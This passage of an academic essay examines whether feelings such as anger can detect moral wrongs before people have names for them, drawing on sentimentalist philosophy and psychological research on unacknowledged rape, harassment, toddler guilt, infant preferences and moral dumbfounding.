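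The comparison with heat is weaker than it looks. Kauppinen (2017) explains in *Empathy as the Moral Sense?* that for Kripke, the people who introduce a word fix its reference, and later speakers inherit it. If "wrong" worked like that, its reference would depend on the feelings of the people who introduced it. But "slavery is wrong" would not become false if historians discovered that those people had empathized more with slave owners than with slaves. Slote avoids this result by making the connection with empathy part of what "wrong" means, so that any competent speaker can know that connection.

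Kauppinen replies that competent speakers can doubt the connection without being confused. He imagines a shopkeeper named Joachim, who is cold and dour but scrupulously honest from a sense of duty. A man called Immanuel approves of Joachim's motives and recommends the shop to everyone. Joachim has no warmth for Immanuel to catch, so on Slote's theory Immanuel cannot morally approve of him, though it seems obvious that he can.

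Empathy's bias is the more serious difficulty for unnamed wrongs. People feel more for those who are close to them, similar to them or visibly in trouble. Prinz (2011) argues in *Against Empathy* that empathy is not a reliable guide to moral truth. Sophie de Grouchy, who wrote about sympathy in the 1790s, thought that privileged people who had skipped the "school of pain and adversity" would lack compassion. These people also have the most influence over a community's vocabulary. If they feel no unease at how others treat their servants, they will see no need for a word for it.

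Slote (2010), in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, answers that more empathy would correct biased empathy. His standard is the *fully* empathic person, and he thinks a society can fall far short of it, which explains why slaveholders and patriarchs found it so hard to recognize their own wrongdoing. He also suggests that people whose empathy stops at their own group may not have fully developed moral concepts.

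This reply preserves the claim that unnamed wrongs are real, but it somewhat weakens the claim that feeling detects them. A community can no longer find out what is wrong from the chill its members actually feel. They have to know what they would feel if their empathy were complete, and it is hard to say when it is complete without already knowing who is being wronged. Slote can't require equal concern for everyone, because he thinks it is worse to ignore a child drowning in front of us than a distant child in danger. His view therefore allows some unevenness in empathy, and people need a way to tell which kinds are legitimate.

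In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2013) defends a role for empathy as long as people regulate it. In the later article, he proposes that they imagine how an unprejudiced, unselfish person would feel in the place of those affected. This is good advice, but a person who follows it relies on her ideas about prejudice as well as on her feelings.

### When is anger warranted?

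Other sentimentalists separate having a feeling from judging that the feeling is warranted. Allan Gibbard holds that to think an act wrong is to think it rational to feel guilty for doing it and to resent others who do it. To call a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson give a similar account of evaluative concepts in general. On their account, to call something shameful is to say that shame is a fitting response to it. Philosophers call these theories *fitting-attitude* views.

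As with the whispered joke, whether an emotion fits is separate from whether there are other reasons to have it or avoid it. In a standard example, a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire it. The threat gives you an excellent reason to admire the demon but does not make it admirable. Likewise, Raquel may have good reasons to calm down, such as not wanting to spoil the evening, but they do not show that the stranger did nothing wrong.

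On this view, a moral judgment requires more than feeling. A dog can be angry, but it presumably cannot wonder whether its anger is warranted. To wonder that, a person must be able to see that her anger could be mistaken, and she needs some standard to judge it by. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) describes one group of sentimentalists as holding that people use evaluative concepts to regulate their attitudes by reflection and argument. Gibbard originally suggested that the capacity to accept norms evolved because it helped people coordinate through language. If so, moral judgment as a whole depends on language, though no particular judgment requires a special word. By this standard, even his outraged child must think her outrage makes sense, as well as feel it.

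The fitting-attitude view describes Jaggar's women much better than Prinz does. They are angry but have not judged that anyone wronged them, because they do not think their anger is warranted. Raquel believes she ought to feel flattered. Surprisingly, the view also implies that as long as she believes her anger is out of place, she does not judge the stranger's act to be wrong, however angry she is.

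It may seem too harsh to say that Raquel has made no moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate position, also Kauppinen's, that an emotion can make an act *appear* wrong to someone who does not judge it to be wrong. His example is Mark Twain's Huck Finn, who believes he ought to reveal where the runaway slave Jim is hiding, although doing so appears wrong to him. Raquel's anger could likewise make the stranger's act appear wrong to her, and she would still have to decide whether to believe that it is.

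### The circularity objection

These theories explain wrongness in terms of resentment, guilt or anger, so they also have to explain what those emotions are. Suppose that a wrong act is one that warrants resentment, and that resentment is anger at being wronged. Then a wrong act is one that warrants anger at being wronged. Nobody could learn what "wrong" means from this definition, because they would already need to know what it means to understand the definition.

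The objection also concerns the order in which people acquire feelings and concepts. If a person cannot resent something until she thinks someone has wronged her, resentment cannot come before the concept of wrongness. It could still come before a more specific concept, since Wood could resent the professor by thinking simply that he had wronged her. The objection therefore threatens the sentimentalist account of where morality comes from more than it threatens the claim that people can feel unnamed wrongs.

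Sentimentalists can reply by describing the emotions without using moral concepts. Prinz describes them in terms of bodily changes, and Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, describes them in terms of what they direct people to do. Fear of a loose gorilla directs a person to get away to protect herself, even if she cannot identify what about the gorilla frightens her. A sentimentalist could similarly describe anger as directing a person to confront whoever has crossed her. She could be in that state without any concept of wrongness.

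But if anger requires no moral concepts, sentimentalists have to explain why only some anger has anything to do with morality. Friedrich's customer kicks the vending machine without thinking that it has wronged him. In his 2017 article, Kauppinen agrees that anger as such does not present anyone as a wrongdoer. He thinks it does so when the angry person expects others to share her anger, and when it comes from a disposition that would make her pleased to see the offender punished. These conditions seem to exclude the customer's anger at the vending machine. However, the angry person expects that other people *ought* to be angry too, which is more than bare feeling, though not yet the concept of a moral wrong.

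The same difficulty affects the idea of fit, because whether anger is accurate depends on how it presents its object. If anger presents its object as a wrong, the account is circular again. If anger presents its object only as an obstacle, anger at the vending machine is accurate too. A better answer, between these two, might be that anger presents an act as showing disregard by someone who could have taken more care. A small child can probably notice that another child is ignoring her before she has any idea of wrongness, and machines cannot disregard anyone. If something like this is right, a feeling can come before the concept of wrongness and still be about roughly the right thing.

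### No priority

David Wiggins and John McDowell accept the circle but deny that it is a defect. They compare values with colors. People cannot explain what it is to be red without mentioning how red things look. But a value *merits* a response, rather than merely tending to cause one as a color does. McDowell says that neither the response nor the property comes first, and calls them "siblings". Wiggins argues that nobody can identify the response without using the concept of the property.

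Humor makes this easier to believe. Amusement is hard to define except as the response to what people find funny. Laughter can't define it, because people also laugh from nerves. "Funny" is equally hard to define without mentioning amusement. Children still learn both, and their sense of humor changes as they learn.

This "no-priority" view is about what explains what, so it allows either the feeling or the concept to come first in time. A woman could be angry for years before she finds the concept that makes sense of her anger. Wiggins and McDowell would deny only that her anger was already complete and that the concept merely recorded it. This is close to Jaggar's upward spiral of emotion and theory.

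McDowell adds that people do not have the virtuous person's view of a situation unless that view moves them to act. By that standard, the factory workers who used "sexual harassment" as a joke knew the phrase but lacked the virtuous person's view of the situations it describes.

The view is less helpful to someone trying to discover a wrong. It says that an act is wrong if it merits a certain response, and on one version, an act merits that response if a virtuous person would have it. In the Argos of *The Suppliants*, nobody had learned to object to forced marriage as such. A citizen who asked what a virtuous man would feel about it would have had to imagine someone unlike anyone he knew.

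### Nichols on feelings and rules

Shaun Nichols agrees that morality depends on emotion, but he thinks it also depends on a body of rules. Children treat some of the rules they learn as conventions. They think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Nichols thinks this is because people treat a rule as moral when it is *affect-backed*, meaning that it forbids a kind of action that upsets them anyway. Most people dislike seeing others suffer, so a rule against hurting people has this backing.

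Nichols cites psychopaths as evidence because they lack the usual response to suffering and seem to have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. The philosopher Joshua May disputes this evidence, arguing that defects in psychopaths' reasoning better explain their difficulty. Nichols does not claim that people must feel something each time they make a moral judgment. Someone reading a contract can coolly apply a rule against fraud.

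On this account, distress without a rule is not a moral judgment. A father may wince when a nurse vaccinates his baby without thinking she has done anything wrong. This is a plausible limit on what distress alone can show. People can still judge wrongs they have no name for, because they usually have some general rule, such as one against pestering people, that covers part of what happened.

Nichols also argues that feeling influences how a society's morality changes, because norms that forbid what already upsets people are more likely to last and spread. This may be one reason the idea of sexual harassment caught on once people heard about it. But the same conduct had distressed women for generations without leading to a rule against it. Nichols's theory is better at explaining why such a rule survives than why anyone thinks of it.

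### A trainee in a hospice

Imagine a trainee nurse in a hospice, Ines, whose brother died last year. Her supervisor once asked whether she would tell a frightened family about his death, and she agreed. Her story calmed them. Now he asks her in front of every new family. He is fond of her and cares deeply about the patients. The families thank her, and her colleagues say she has a gift. No rule forbids what he is doing, and nobody there has a word for it. But each time he turns to her, Ines feels a surge of anger at him and is ashamed of it afterward. Suppose he is in fact wronging her by using her grief to comfort other people in a setting where she can hardly refuse.

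The moral sense Hutcheson describes would probably miss the wrong, because it approves above all of a calm desire for other people's happiness, which the supervisor plainly has. Hume would not count Ines's anger as moral disapproval while she is thinking only of her own position. If she heard of another trainee in the same position and felt a similar unease, that feeling would, for Hume, be her moral judgment. Feeling would then come first in both time and explanation, since nothing else would make her condemn the supervisor.

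Slote could say that Ines's feeling detects something. The supervisor's concern for her is incomplete, and a fully empathic observer would feel a chill at that. The act would be wrong even if no observer ever felt this chill, so the feeling would come first only as evidence of the wrongness. But everyone might miss it, because the families' relief is visible and Ines hides her distress. An observer might also sympathize with the supervisor, which would be a good example of Watson's argument in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism* that we can empathize with someone and still judge that he acted wrongly.

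Prinz's theory gives feeling the greatest priority. On this view, if Ines is disposed to blame people who do this sort of thing, her anger is already the judgment that her supervisor is wronging her, even before she has a word for it. Her disposition also makes the act wrong, at least for her. Her colleagues, who approve of it, would not be making a mistake.

Nichols would say that she has a strong aversion but makes no moral judgment until she connects the aversion with a rule. She might find one, perhaps that people should not press others to relive painful events. If she doesn't, feeling might come before the rule only over a longer period. Several trainees might quit, the hospice might forbid the practice, and the rule might last because people who hear about the practice find it upsetting.

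For Wiggins and McDowell, her anger could come first in time but could not by itself explain what is wrong. She would come to understand her anger and the supervisor's conduct together, by seeing what about his conduct merits the anger.

The fitting-attitude view captures Ines's uncertainty best. Gibbard, D'Arms and Jacobson can say that feeling explains the concept of wrongness, because the concept is about when anger and guilt are warranted. They can also say that Ines's anger comes before her judgment and raises the question of whether it is warranted, without settling it. When she is still ashamed of the anger and puts it down to grief, she has not yet judged that her supervisor is doing anything wrong.

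## What evidence is there that distress comes before the label?

Ines is imaginary, so her story can't show whether real people feel anger before they make a moral judgment. This is hard to test because psychologists would have to measure how people feel about some treatment while nobody has a concept for it, and keep measuring until somebody comes up with one. Instead, they have studied adults who know a word but do not apply it to what happened to them, children who are just learning moral words, and people who seem to judge or choose before they can explain why.

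### Women who do not use the word "rape"

Many rape victims do not call what happened to them rape. To identify them, researchers ask women whether they have experienced acts described in plain terms, such as a man using force to have sex with a woman against her will. They then ask the women whether anyone has raped them, or offer a list of labels that includes "rape" and "miscommunication". Psychologists call it *unacknowledged rape* when a woman reports an act that meets the researchers' definition of rape but does not call it rape.

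Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape*, combined 28 studies of 5,917 women who had been raped since the age of 14. On average, 60.4% of them did not acknowledge the experience as rape, though the figure ranged across samples from 27.6% to 88.2%. It was higher in samples of college students (62.7%) than in other samples (50.0%). Wilson and Miller suggest that acknowledgment develops gradually, and that the students' experiences were probably more recent. If so, many women apply the label only later. But researchers have rarely followed the same women over time, and the students may differ from the other women in other ways.

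These figures do not mean that most of the women saw nothing wrong. In several of the studies, researchers counted a woman as not acknowledging the rape even if she answered that she was the victim of a crime other than rape or sexual assault. The lowest figure came from a study that asked about "sexual assault" instead of rape and allowed the answer "maybe". *Nonconsensual Sexual Experience Acknowledgment* adds that people understand words such as "victim" and "rape" differently, and that many prefer not to label themselves. A woman may avoid the word "rape" because the man is her boyfriend, even though she knows he wronged her.

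Researchers disagree about how distressed women who do not call their experience rape are compared with women who do. *It Happened to a Friend of Mine* reports that they suffer the same anxiety and depression, and that their problems last longer, often because they do not seek help. Wilson and Miller found the evidence more mixed. In two of the studies they discuss, women who acknowledged the rape had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Other studies found that women who acknowledged it had fewer difficulties, or that acknowledgment made no difference.

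Women are more likely to use the word "rape" after a violent attack, and violence may itself cause symptoms. Any difference in symptoms between women who use the word and women who don't may therefore partly reflect how violent the assaults were.

Wilson and Miller still warn clinicians not to assume that a woman who avoids the word is unharmed. They suggest that she may blame herself for what happened, and that the self-blame may add to her depression. She would then be distressed before she applies the label, but some of her distress would be about what she did. A questionnaire that measures only how depressed she is will not distinguish her from a woman who is depressed because she feels wronged.

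### Harassment by any other name

In studies of sexual harassment, researchers ask employees about specific behavior, such as unwanted touching or sexual remarks, and separately whether they would call it sexual harassment. Only about 20% to 30% of the women who report such behavior use the term.

*Outcomes of Self-Labeling Sexual Harassment* (Magley, Hulin, Fitzgerald and DeNardo, 1999) compared harassed women who labeled their experience sexual harassment with harassed women who did not. Both groups showed similar harm to their mental health, physical health and working lives. Munson, Miner and Hulin (2001) reported the same pattern in the US military. The frequency of the harassment seems to matter more than the label, since other studies have found worse effects in women who were harassed more often.

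This is some of the best evidence about women like Carmita Wood. It is evidence against the idea that women suffer because they have learned to call certain conduct harassment. If the label caused the distress, women who rejected the label should have felt better. We can reasonably infer that the same conduct also distressed women before 1975, when nobody had the label.

However, the women in these surveys lived in a society that had used the phrase for more than twenty years. They had almost certainly heard it, and some must have considered it and decided it did not fit. The surveys therefore show that a woman can be distressed without applying the concept to her own case, but not what she would feel if neither she nor anyone else had the concept.

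The distress may also be a response to injury rather than to wrongness. People who fall off ladders have pain and anxiety too, though nobody has wronged them. Months of unwanted touching would probably wear a woman down even if she had no sense that it was unjust. Researchers could separate the two by comparing harassment with equally unpleasant but fair treatment, such as a necessary run of night shifts, and asking about resentment as well as anxiety.

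Distress may nonetheless help people recognize a wrong later. *A Latent Class Analysis of Reproductive Coercion Experiences* looked at people whose partners had interfered with their decisions about contraception or pregnancy. Those who had also experienced other violence from a partner were about twice as likely to belong to the group that most readily acknowledged the coercion and talked about it. The researchers suggest that the consequences of repeated violence can be warning signs. But they note that victims can stop blaming themselves once the people they tell see the behavior as violent, so some of the recognition may come from listeners.

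### Toddlers who think they broke something

Adults who reject a label still have the general concept of wrongness. Very young children may not, so Nathan cites research on toddlers' guilt to support preconceptual moral awareness. In a common experiment, an adult lends a child a treasured toy that experimenters have rigged to break, such as a teddy bear whose arm falls off.

Drummond and colleagues (2017), in *Helping the One You Hurt*, tried a version of this with 32 toddlers averaging almost two and a half years old. Some often confessed and tried to repair the toy, which the researchers called a guilt-like response. Others often avoided the adult and seldom confessed or tried to repair anything, which they called shame-like. Earlier and later studies have linked the guilt-like response to helping the person harmed. But in *Conscience in Toddlerhood* (2023), toddlers who showed guilt were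 no more likely than those who showed shame to comfort an apparently injured researcher or to share their belongings.

A child might repair a toy out of sympathy for its owner without feeling guilty. To separate sympathy from guilt, Vaish and colleagues (2016), in *The early emergence of guilt-motivated prosocial behavior*, varied whether the child or an adult caused an accident and whether it harmed anyone. In the harmful version, the accident knocked down another person's block tower. The 64 three-year-olds did most to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. The 62 two-year-olds repaired more whenever someone was harmed, whoever caused it. The younger children therefore showed sympathy, and only the older ones showed guilt.

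Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) looked for signs of emotion in two- and three-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a person is aroused. When the children accidentally harmed someone and could not put it right, their pupils widened. Their arousal fell if they could repair the harm. When someone else had caused the harm, their arousal also fell if another person helped the victim. The children apparently cared about making amends themselves, as well as whether the victim got help.

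These experiments give fairly good evidence that toddlers feel uncomfortable about having hurt somebody. It is less clear that the feeling is about a wrong, because the experimenters had arranged the accidents and the children had done nothing wrong. Adults can also feel terrible about blameless accidents, as a careful driver does after hitting a child who ran in front of the car. A toddler who feels this way has noticed that she caused harm, which is often a sign of wrongdoing but is not the same thing.

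Shame is an even less specific sign. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (Nikolić and Hepach, 2026), a review, describes a study in which children aged three to five showed more shame after failing at a puzzle than after the mishap with a stranger's toy bear. How ashamed these children looked was therefore not a reliable guide to which act was morally worse.

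Another experiment in the review comes closer to a sense of unfairness. Children aged three to five asked an adult for a sticker. When the adult needed the sticker and they did not, the children held their upper bodies lower afterward than when their request was justified. A depth camera recorded their posture, so the result did not depend on an observer's impression. Nothing broke in this experiment, and the requests differed mainly in whether they were justified.

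But by that age children have heard a lot about sharing. Even the two-year-olds in the toy experiments had probably heard "sorry" and "naughty" many times. Children react similarly to broken toys at 18 months, though Nikolić and Hepach think researchers cannot yet tell whether these reactions are guilt or general helpfulness. Nearly all the children came from Western countries, so researchers can also learn little from these studies about how much a child's upbringing shapes the feeling.

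### Infants who prefer helpers

Infants are too young to have learned moral words. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) describes an experiment in which six- and ten-month-olds watched a wooden character try to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants these two characters, all twelve younger infants and fourteen of the sixteen older ones reached for the one that had pushed the climber up.

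Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, proposed a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, so infants may have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. When the climber instead bounced at the bottom after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that in this version the climber's eyes did not point toward the top of the hill, which made it harder for infants to tell what it was trying to do.

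A much larger replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, later found no preference for the helper. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Among the 567 infants the researchers could include, 49.3% of those who saw the social version chose the helper. In a control version, in which the characters pushed an object that did not behave like a living thing, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

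The preference may still exist in other settings. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that takes the failed replication into account, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers. It estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly. The meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects, so 64% may be too high.

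*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a different show, in which a bear drops its ball and a rabbit either returns it or runs off with it. The infants watched recordings at home over a video call. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, averaging 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the other.

The preference became much weaker when a rabbit behaved inconsistently. In the second experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never changed. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall. The researchers found a preference in their planned analysis but not in their additional ones. The infants did not seem to notice the change in behavior. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the infants showed no preference.

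This limitation matters for unnamed wrongs because the people who commit them rarely hinder others all the time. Ines's supervisor is fond of her and good to his patients, so a feeling that could pick out only thoroughly nasty people would miss him.

Even a reliable preference for helpers would not amount to a feeling that something is wrong. An infant who reaches for one puppet may simply like it better, just as an adult may prefer a cheerful colleague to a gloomy one without thinking the gloomy one has done anything wrong. Infants' preferences are perhaps a starting point for moral feelings such as indignation.

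### Judgments without reasons

Adults sometimes condemn an act and then struggle to explain why. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 30 university students about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In the best known, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once while traveling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward.

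Most of the students said this was wrong. They mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they could not explain it and just knew the act was wrong. Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, often emotional ones, and that people look for reasons afterward.

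Critics answered that the students did have reasons. The sentimentalist Daniel Jacobson pointed out that a reckless act can be wrong even if it turns out well. We would criticize someone who played Russian roulette and survived, and Julie and Mark also took a serious risk with their relationship. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many participants did not believe the act was as harmless as the story claimed. Others appealed to a moral norm against incest, which is a reason even if it has nothing to do with harm. After the researchers excluded both groups, almost none of the remaining participants condemned the act without a reason.

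McHugh and colleagues have since defended Haidt's result. They found dumbfounding again in new interviews and questionnaires, and later in samples from outside the West. They also found that people who cited a principle against harm often failed to apply it to other cases, which suggests that some had adopted it to defend a verdict they already held. This is a fair reply to Royzman and colleagues, but a person can apply a principle inconsistently and still be influenced by it.

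Whoever is right, dumbfounding is almost the reverse of sensing a wrong without having a name for it. The students had a word for incest and had known since childhood that people condemn it, but they lacked a justification. The experiment shows that people can hold on to a moral judgment they cannot defend, which makes it easier to believe that Raquel could be sure something was not ok before she could say what. But the students, unlike Raquel, had a taboo they may have been repeating.

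Feelings can also lead people to condemn someone who has done nothing wrong. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized students to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The students then read about Dan, a student representative who chooses discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. When the description contained their word, some of them condemned him, and one suspected that he was "up to something". Such effects seem to be small at best. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments on whether irrelevant disgust makes moral judgments harsher and found a very slight effect, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

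### A hunch about cards

If bodily feelings can warn people of something before they know about it, this should also happen outside morality. The neuroscientist Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported such a case in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). They asked ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 in play money per card, but their penalties were so heavy that a player who kept choosing them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 per card, but their penalties were light enough that a player who kept choosing them would gain.

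The researchers used skin electrodes to measure how much the players sweated, and stopped the game from time to time to ask what they thought was going on. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly more before reaching for a bad deck. They reported a hunch about the decks only at around card 50, and most could explain the game by card 80. The patients never developed the early sweating and kept choosing badly, even though three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad.

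Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people toward good choices before conscious knowledge does. This might explain why Connie Korbel felt sick before her shifts while still telling herself that the restaurant owner's advances were a game.

But the questions in the experiment were very general, and a player could know something useful without mentioning it. Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the game with more specific questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and many knew this before they consistently acted on it. The detailed questions may have made players think harder about the decks, but their answers show that knowledge can come much earlier than the original interviews suggested. Maia and McClelland showed that players did not need the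 bodily signal, but they did not measure sweating, so the signal may still have been present.

In *Learning on the Iowa Gambling Task Follows Emergence of Knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) found that players started choosing the better decks after they knew which ones they were, and did not find that a difference in sweating came first. The original gambling task result is therefore weak support for the idea that bodily reactions come before knowledge.

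The retests suggest that some people who seemed to feel without understanding, including women who had no name for a wrong, may not have been asked the right question. When Wood called her reasons "personal", she may have been giving a vague answer to a vague question, as some of the players did. She gave a fuller answer at her hearing.

### Does anger need a concept of anger?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that emotions depend on concepts from the start. According to her *theory of constructed emotion*, people without concepts have only *affect*, a sense of feeling pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or worked up. An emotion such as anger arises when a person categorizes her affect using what she has learned about anger and about situations like the one she is in. This usually happens automatically, so she simply feels angry. A racing heart might become fear in a dark street and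 excitement at a concert.

Lindquist, Gendron, Barrett and Dickerson (2014) tested part of this theory on three patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. They gave the patients photographs of people posing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and a neutral expression, and asked them to sort the faces into piles by feeling. Healthy people made roughly one pile for each expression. The patients mostly made pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles. They could still see whether a face showed a bad feeling, but they no longer separated angry faces from frightened ones.

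Three patients are a very small sample, and the disease also damages brain tissue involved in emotion. The task measured how the patients saw other people's faces, not what they felt themselves, so someone who cannot sort pictures of anger may still get angry.

Lindquist and Barrett studied people's own feelings in an earlier experiment, *Constructing Emotion* (2008). They got some participants to think about fear by telling a story about a frightened person, and put some in an unpleasant mood. Only participants who had both thought about fear and been put in the unpleasant mood became more wary of risk, as frightened people do. The concept seems to have turned a bad mood into something like fear. But all the participants already had the concept of fear, so the experiment shows that thinking about a concept can shape a feeling, not what people without the concept would feel.

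Sauter, LeGuen and Haun (2011) found evidence that people can tell emotions apart without having separate words for them. Speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, have no separate everyday words for anger and disgust. The researchers showed them faces that blended the two expressions in different proportions. Like German speakers, who do have separate words, the Maya speakers found it easier to tell two faces apart when one was mostly angry and the other mostly disgusted than when both were mostly angry or both mostly disgusted. Barrett could reasonably answer that the Maya speakers have two concepts and only one word, but that would mean people can have emotion concepts before they have names for them.

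Older research suggests that affect limits what a concept can turn it into. In 1979, Marshall and Zimbardo repeated part of Schachter and Singer's 1962 adrenalin experiment, which Jaggar cites, placing participants with someone who acted cheerful. Participants with unexplained arousal did not come to share the good mood, and those given a larger dose tended to feel worse. If this is right, a physically agitated person cannot easily be talked into feeling delighted, and Raquel's friends would struggle to persuade her that she was only flattered.

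Barrett's theory seriously challenges the view that infants or toddlers feel indignation before they learn any relevant concepts. On this theory, the two-year-old who breaks a toy bear feels bad and worked up, and she comes to feel guilt later, as adults teach her what guilt is. The widened pupils in Hepach and colleagues' experiment fit this description as well as they fit guilt, since pupils show arousal but not what the arousal is about.

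Barrett's theory is much less of a problem in the case of adults who suffer unnamed wrongs. Wood had no concept of sexual harassment, but she had the concepts of anger, insult and fear, and on Barrett's account she could have made any of these emotions out of her distress. Which one she felt would depend partly on what she had learned to expect. When an employer brushes against a woman and her stomach tightens, she might feel angry if she grew up hearing her aunts complain about insolent bosses. Another woman might decide that the job makes her nervous.

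## When is a feeling that conflicts with accepted beliefs to be trusted?

A woman may be angry at her employer even though everyone she knows thinks he is only being friendly, and she more or less agrees. She has to decide whether to trust her anger.

Whether to trust a feeling is a separate question from whether it fits its object. Echeverri, in *Emotional Justification*, imagines Carlos, who is afraid of a small spider in his bathroom. His therapist has told him that most spiders in New York City are harmless, and he keeps telling himself that he shouldn't be afraid. This spider happens to be venomous, so his fear fits it, but the fear is not *justified*, because everything he knows counts against it.

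In hindsight, Raquel's anger fits what the stranger did. But that night she was partly flattered and believed she should feel flattered, so her position looks uncomfortably like Carlos's.

### A prompt to look for reasons, or a reason in itself

The philosopher Michael Brady thinks emotions help people form justified beliefs by making them look for reasons. *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* (Deonna and Teroni, 2025) compares emotions on this view to alarm bells. Someone who is frightened by a noise in the night gets up to see what made it. What she finds may justify the belief that she is in danger, but her fear only made her look. In the same way, Raquel's anger should make her ask why she reacted so differently from her friends. If she finds good reasons for her anger, those reasons will support her belief that what the man did was not ok.

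Tappolet and others think the emotion is itself a reason for belief. Someone who sees a red ball has a reason to believe the ball is red without arguing for it, and on this view Raquel's anger likewise gives her a reason to believe that the man did something wrong. This support is *defeasible*: further information, called a *defeater*, can cancel it. If you see a red apple and then remember that you have just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms, you lose your reason to believe the apple is there.

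*Affective Justification* (Harrison, 2021) explains why this second view attracts philosophers. If a feeling could support a belief about value only with the help of another such belief, that belief would need support too, and so on. Emotions offer a way to end this regress, and they are more familiar than a special faculty of moral intuition.

Emotions seem to need reasons of their own. *Being Ambitious About Emotions in Value Epistemology* (Milona 2024) discusses this difficulty along with the unreliability of emotions. If a man says a remark was offensive because it made him angry, we will want to know why it made him angry. Deonna and Teroni describe a view on which emotions, like messengers, pass on evidence without adding any. In Raquel's case, the evidence would be the hand, the smile and the fact that she had never met the man. Her friends know all this too, and they think she is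 lucky. Her anger seems to contribute something, if only by presenting these facts to her as an offense.

Silva argues that neither view explains how Raquel's belief could be justified. She points out that Brady's account would have Raquel search for reasons in exactly the area where her society has misled her. Raquel would probably need years and the help of other women with similar feelings, whereas Brady describes the search mainly as something a person does alone. On Brady's account, her belief would be unjustified until the search succeeded.

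Brady could reply that in the meantime Raquel may suspect the man but is not entitled to conclude anything. That standard is reasonable for a public accusation but demanding for a woman's beliefs about her own evening, and it is hardest to meet for people whose friends will not help them look into what happened.

### How Raquel's beliefs count against her anger

Silva argues mainly against the view that emotions justify beliefs directly. Raquel has learned to think that a man's attention is flattering, which gives her a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think her new belief is false. If she has also learned that women's emotions are irrational, she has an *undercutting* defeater, a reason to distrust the source of the belief. Not every victim will have an undercutting defeater, but Silva argues that a rebutting one is always present, because an outlaw emotion by definition conflicts with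 much of what a person believes. If so, the view fails in the cases Tappolet says it handles well, such as a housewife who believes a woman's place is in the home but keeps wanting to run away.

The obvious response is that bad beliefs should not be able to defeat anything. Silva considers several versions of this. One is that Raquel's belief would not survive careful reflection. But she would be reflecting with the ideas her society gave her, and they support the belief. Requiring the belief to survive years of research and consciousness-raising as well looks like a condition designed to produce the desired answer. It might not even produce it, since some women would still value being housewives afterward, perhaps for new reasons.

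Another version is that Raquel's belief is unjustified because a sexist society is an unreliable source of beliefs. Silva replies that such a society is reliable about some things because it makes them true. She cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that women under male dominance really are more submissive than men, and that people who notice this are justified in believing it. Raquel has correctly learned that men squeeze women they don't know on nights out. If she learned in the same way that this is flattering, Silva thinks that belief may also be justified, even though it is false.

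This last step is questionable. Someone can be a good source on what people do and a poor one on whether they should do it. If we judge what Raquel learned about each separately, her belief that she should be flattered may turn out to be unjustified after all, and then it would not defeat her anger. But that would not help her that night, because she could not tell which of her lessons were bad.

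### Silva's solution

In her own solution, Silva assumes that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. She draws on *standpoint epistemology*, which holds that oppressed people are better placed than others to understand their own oppression. Women are more reliable than men about relations between men and women, partly because a person's social position affects what she is emotionally sensitive to.

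Emotions also have an advantage over reasoning when a person has absorbed false beliefs, because they are relatively insulated from what she thinks. This is why people keep fearing spiders they know are harmless. Raquel's anger could therefore respond to something about the man's behavior that her beliefs would lead her to dismiss.

Silva recognizes that insulation cannot be the whole answer, because Raquel's pride at being chosen is also an emotion. Silva therefore adds that a conflicting belief can defeat an outlaw belief only if it is justified and especially common among people who are well placed to judge the subject. The belief that the man's conduct was fine is more common among men, who are not well placed, so it does not defeat Raquel's belief that it was not.

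The rule gives sensible results in some other cases. A man who felt uneasy as he watched the stranger could also have a justified belief, since the rule depends on who typically holds the opposing view. If someone in an egalitarian society feels disgust at a minority, his egalitarian beliefs defeat the disgust, because they are typical of people who know what prejudice is like.

### How insulated are emotions?

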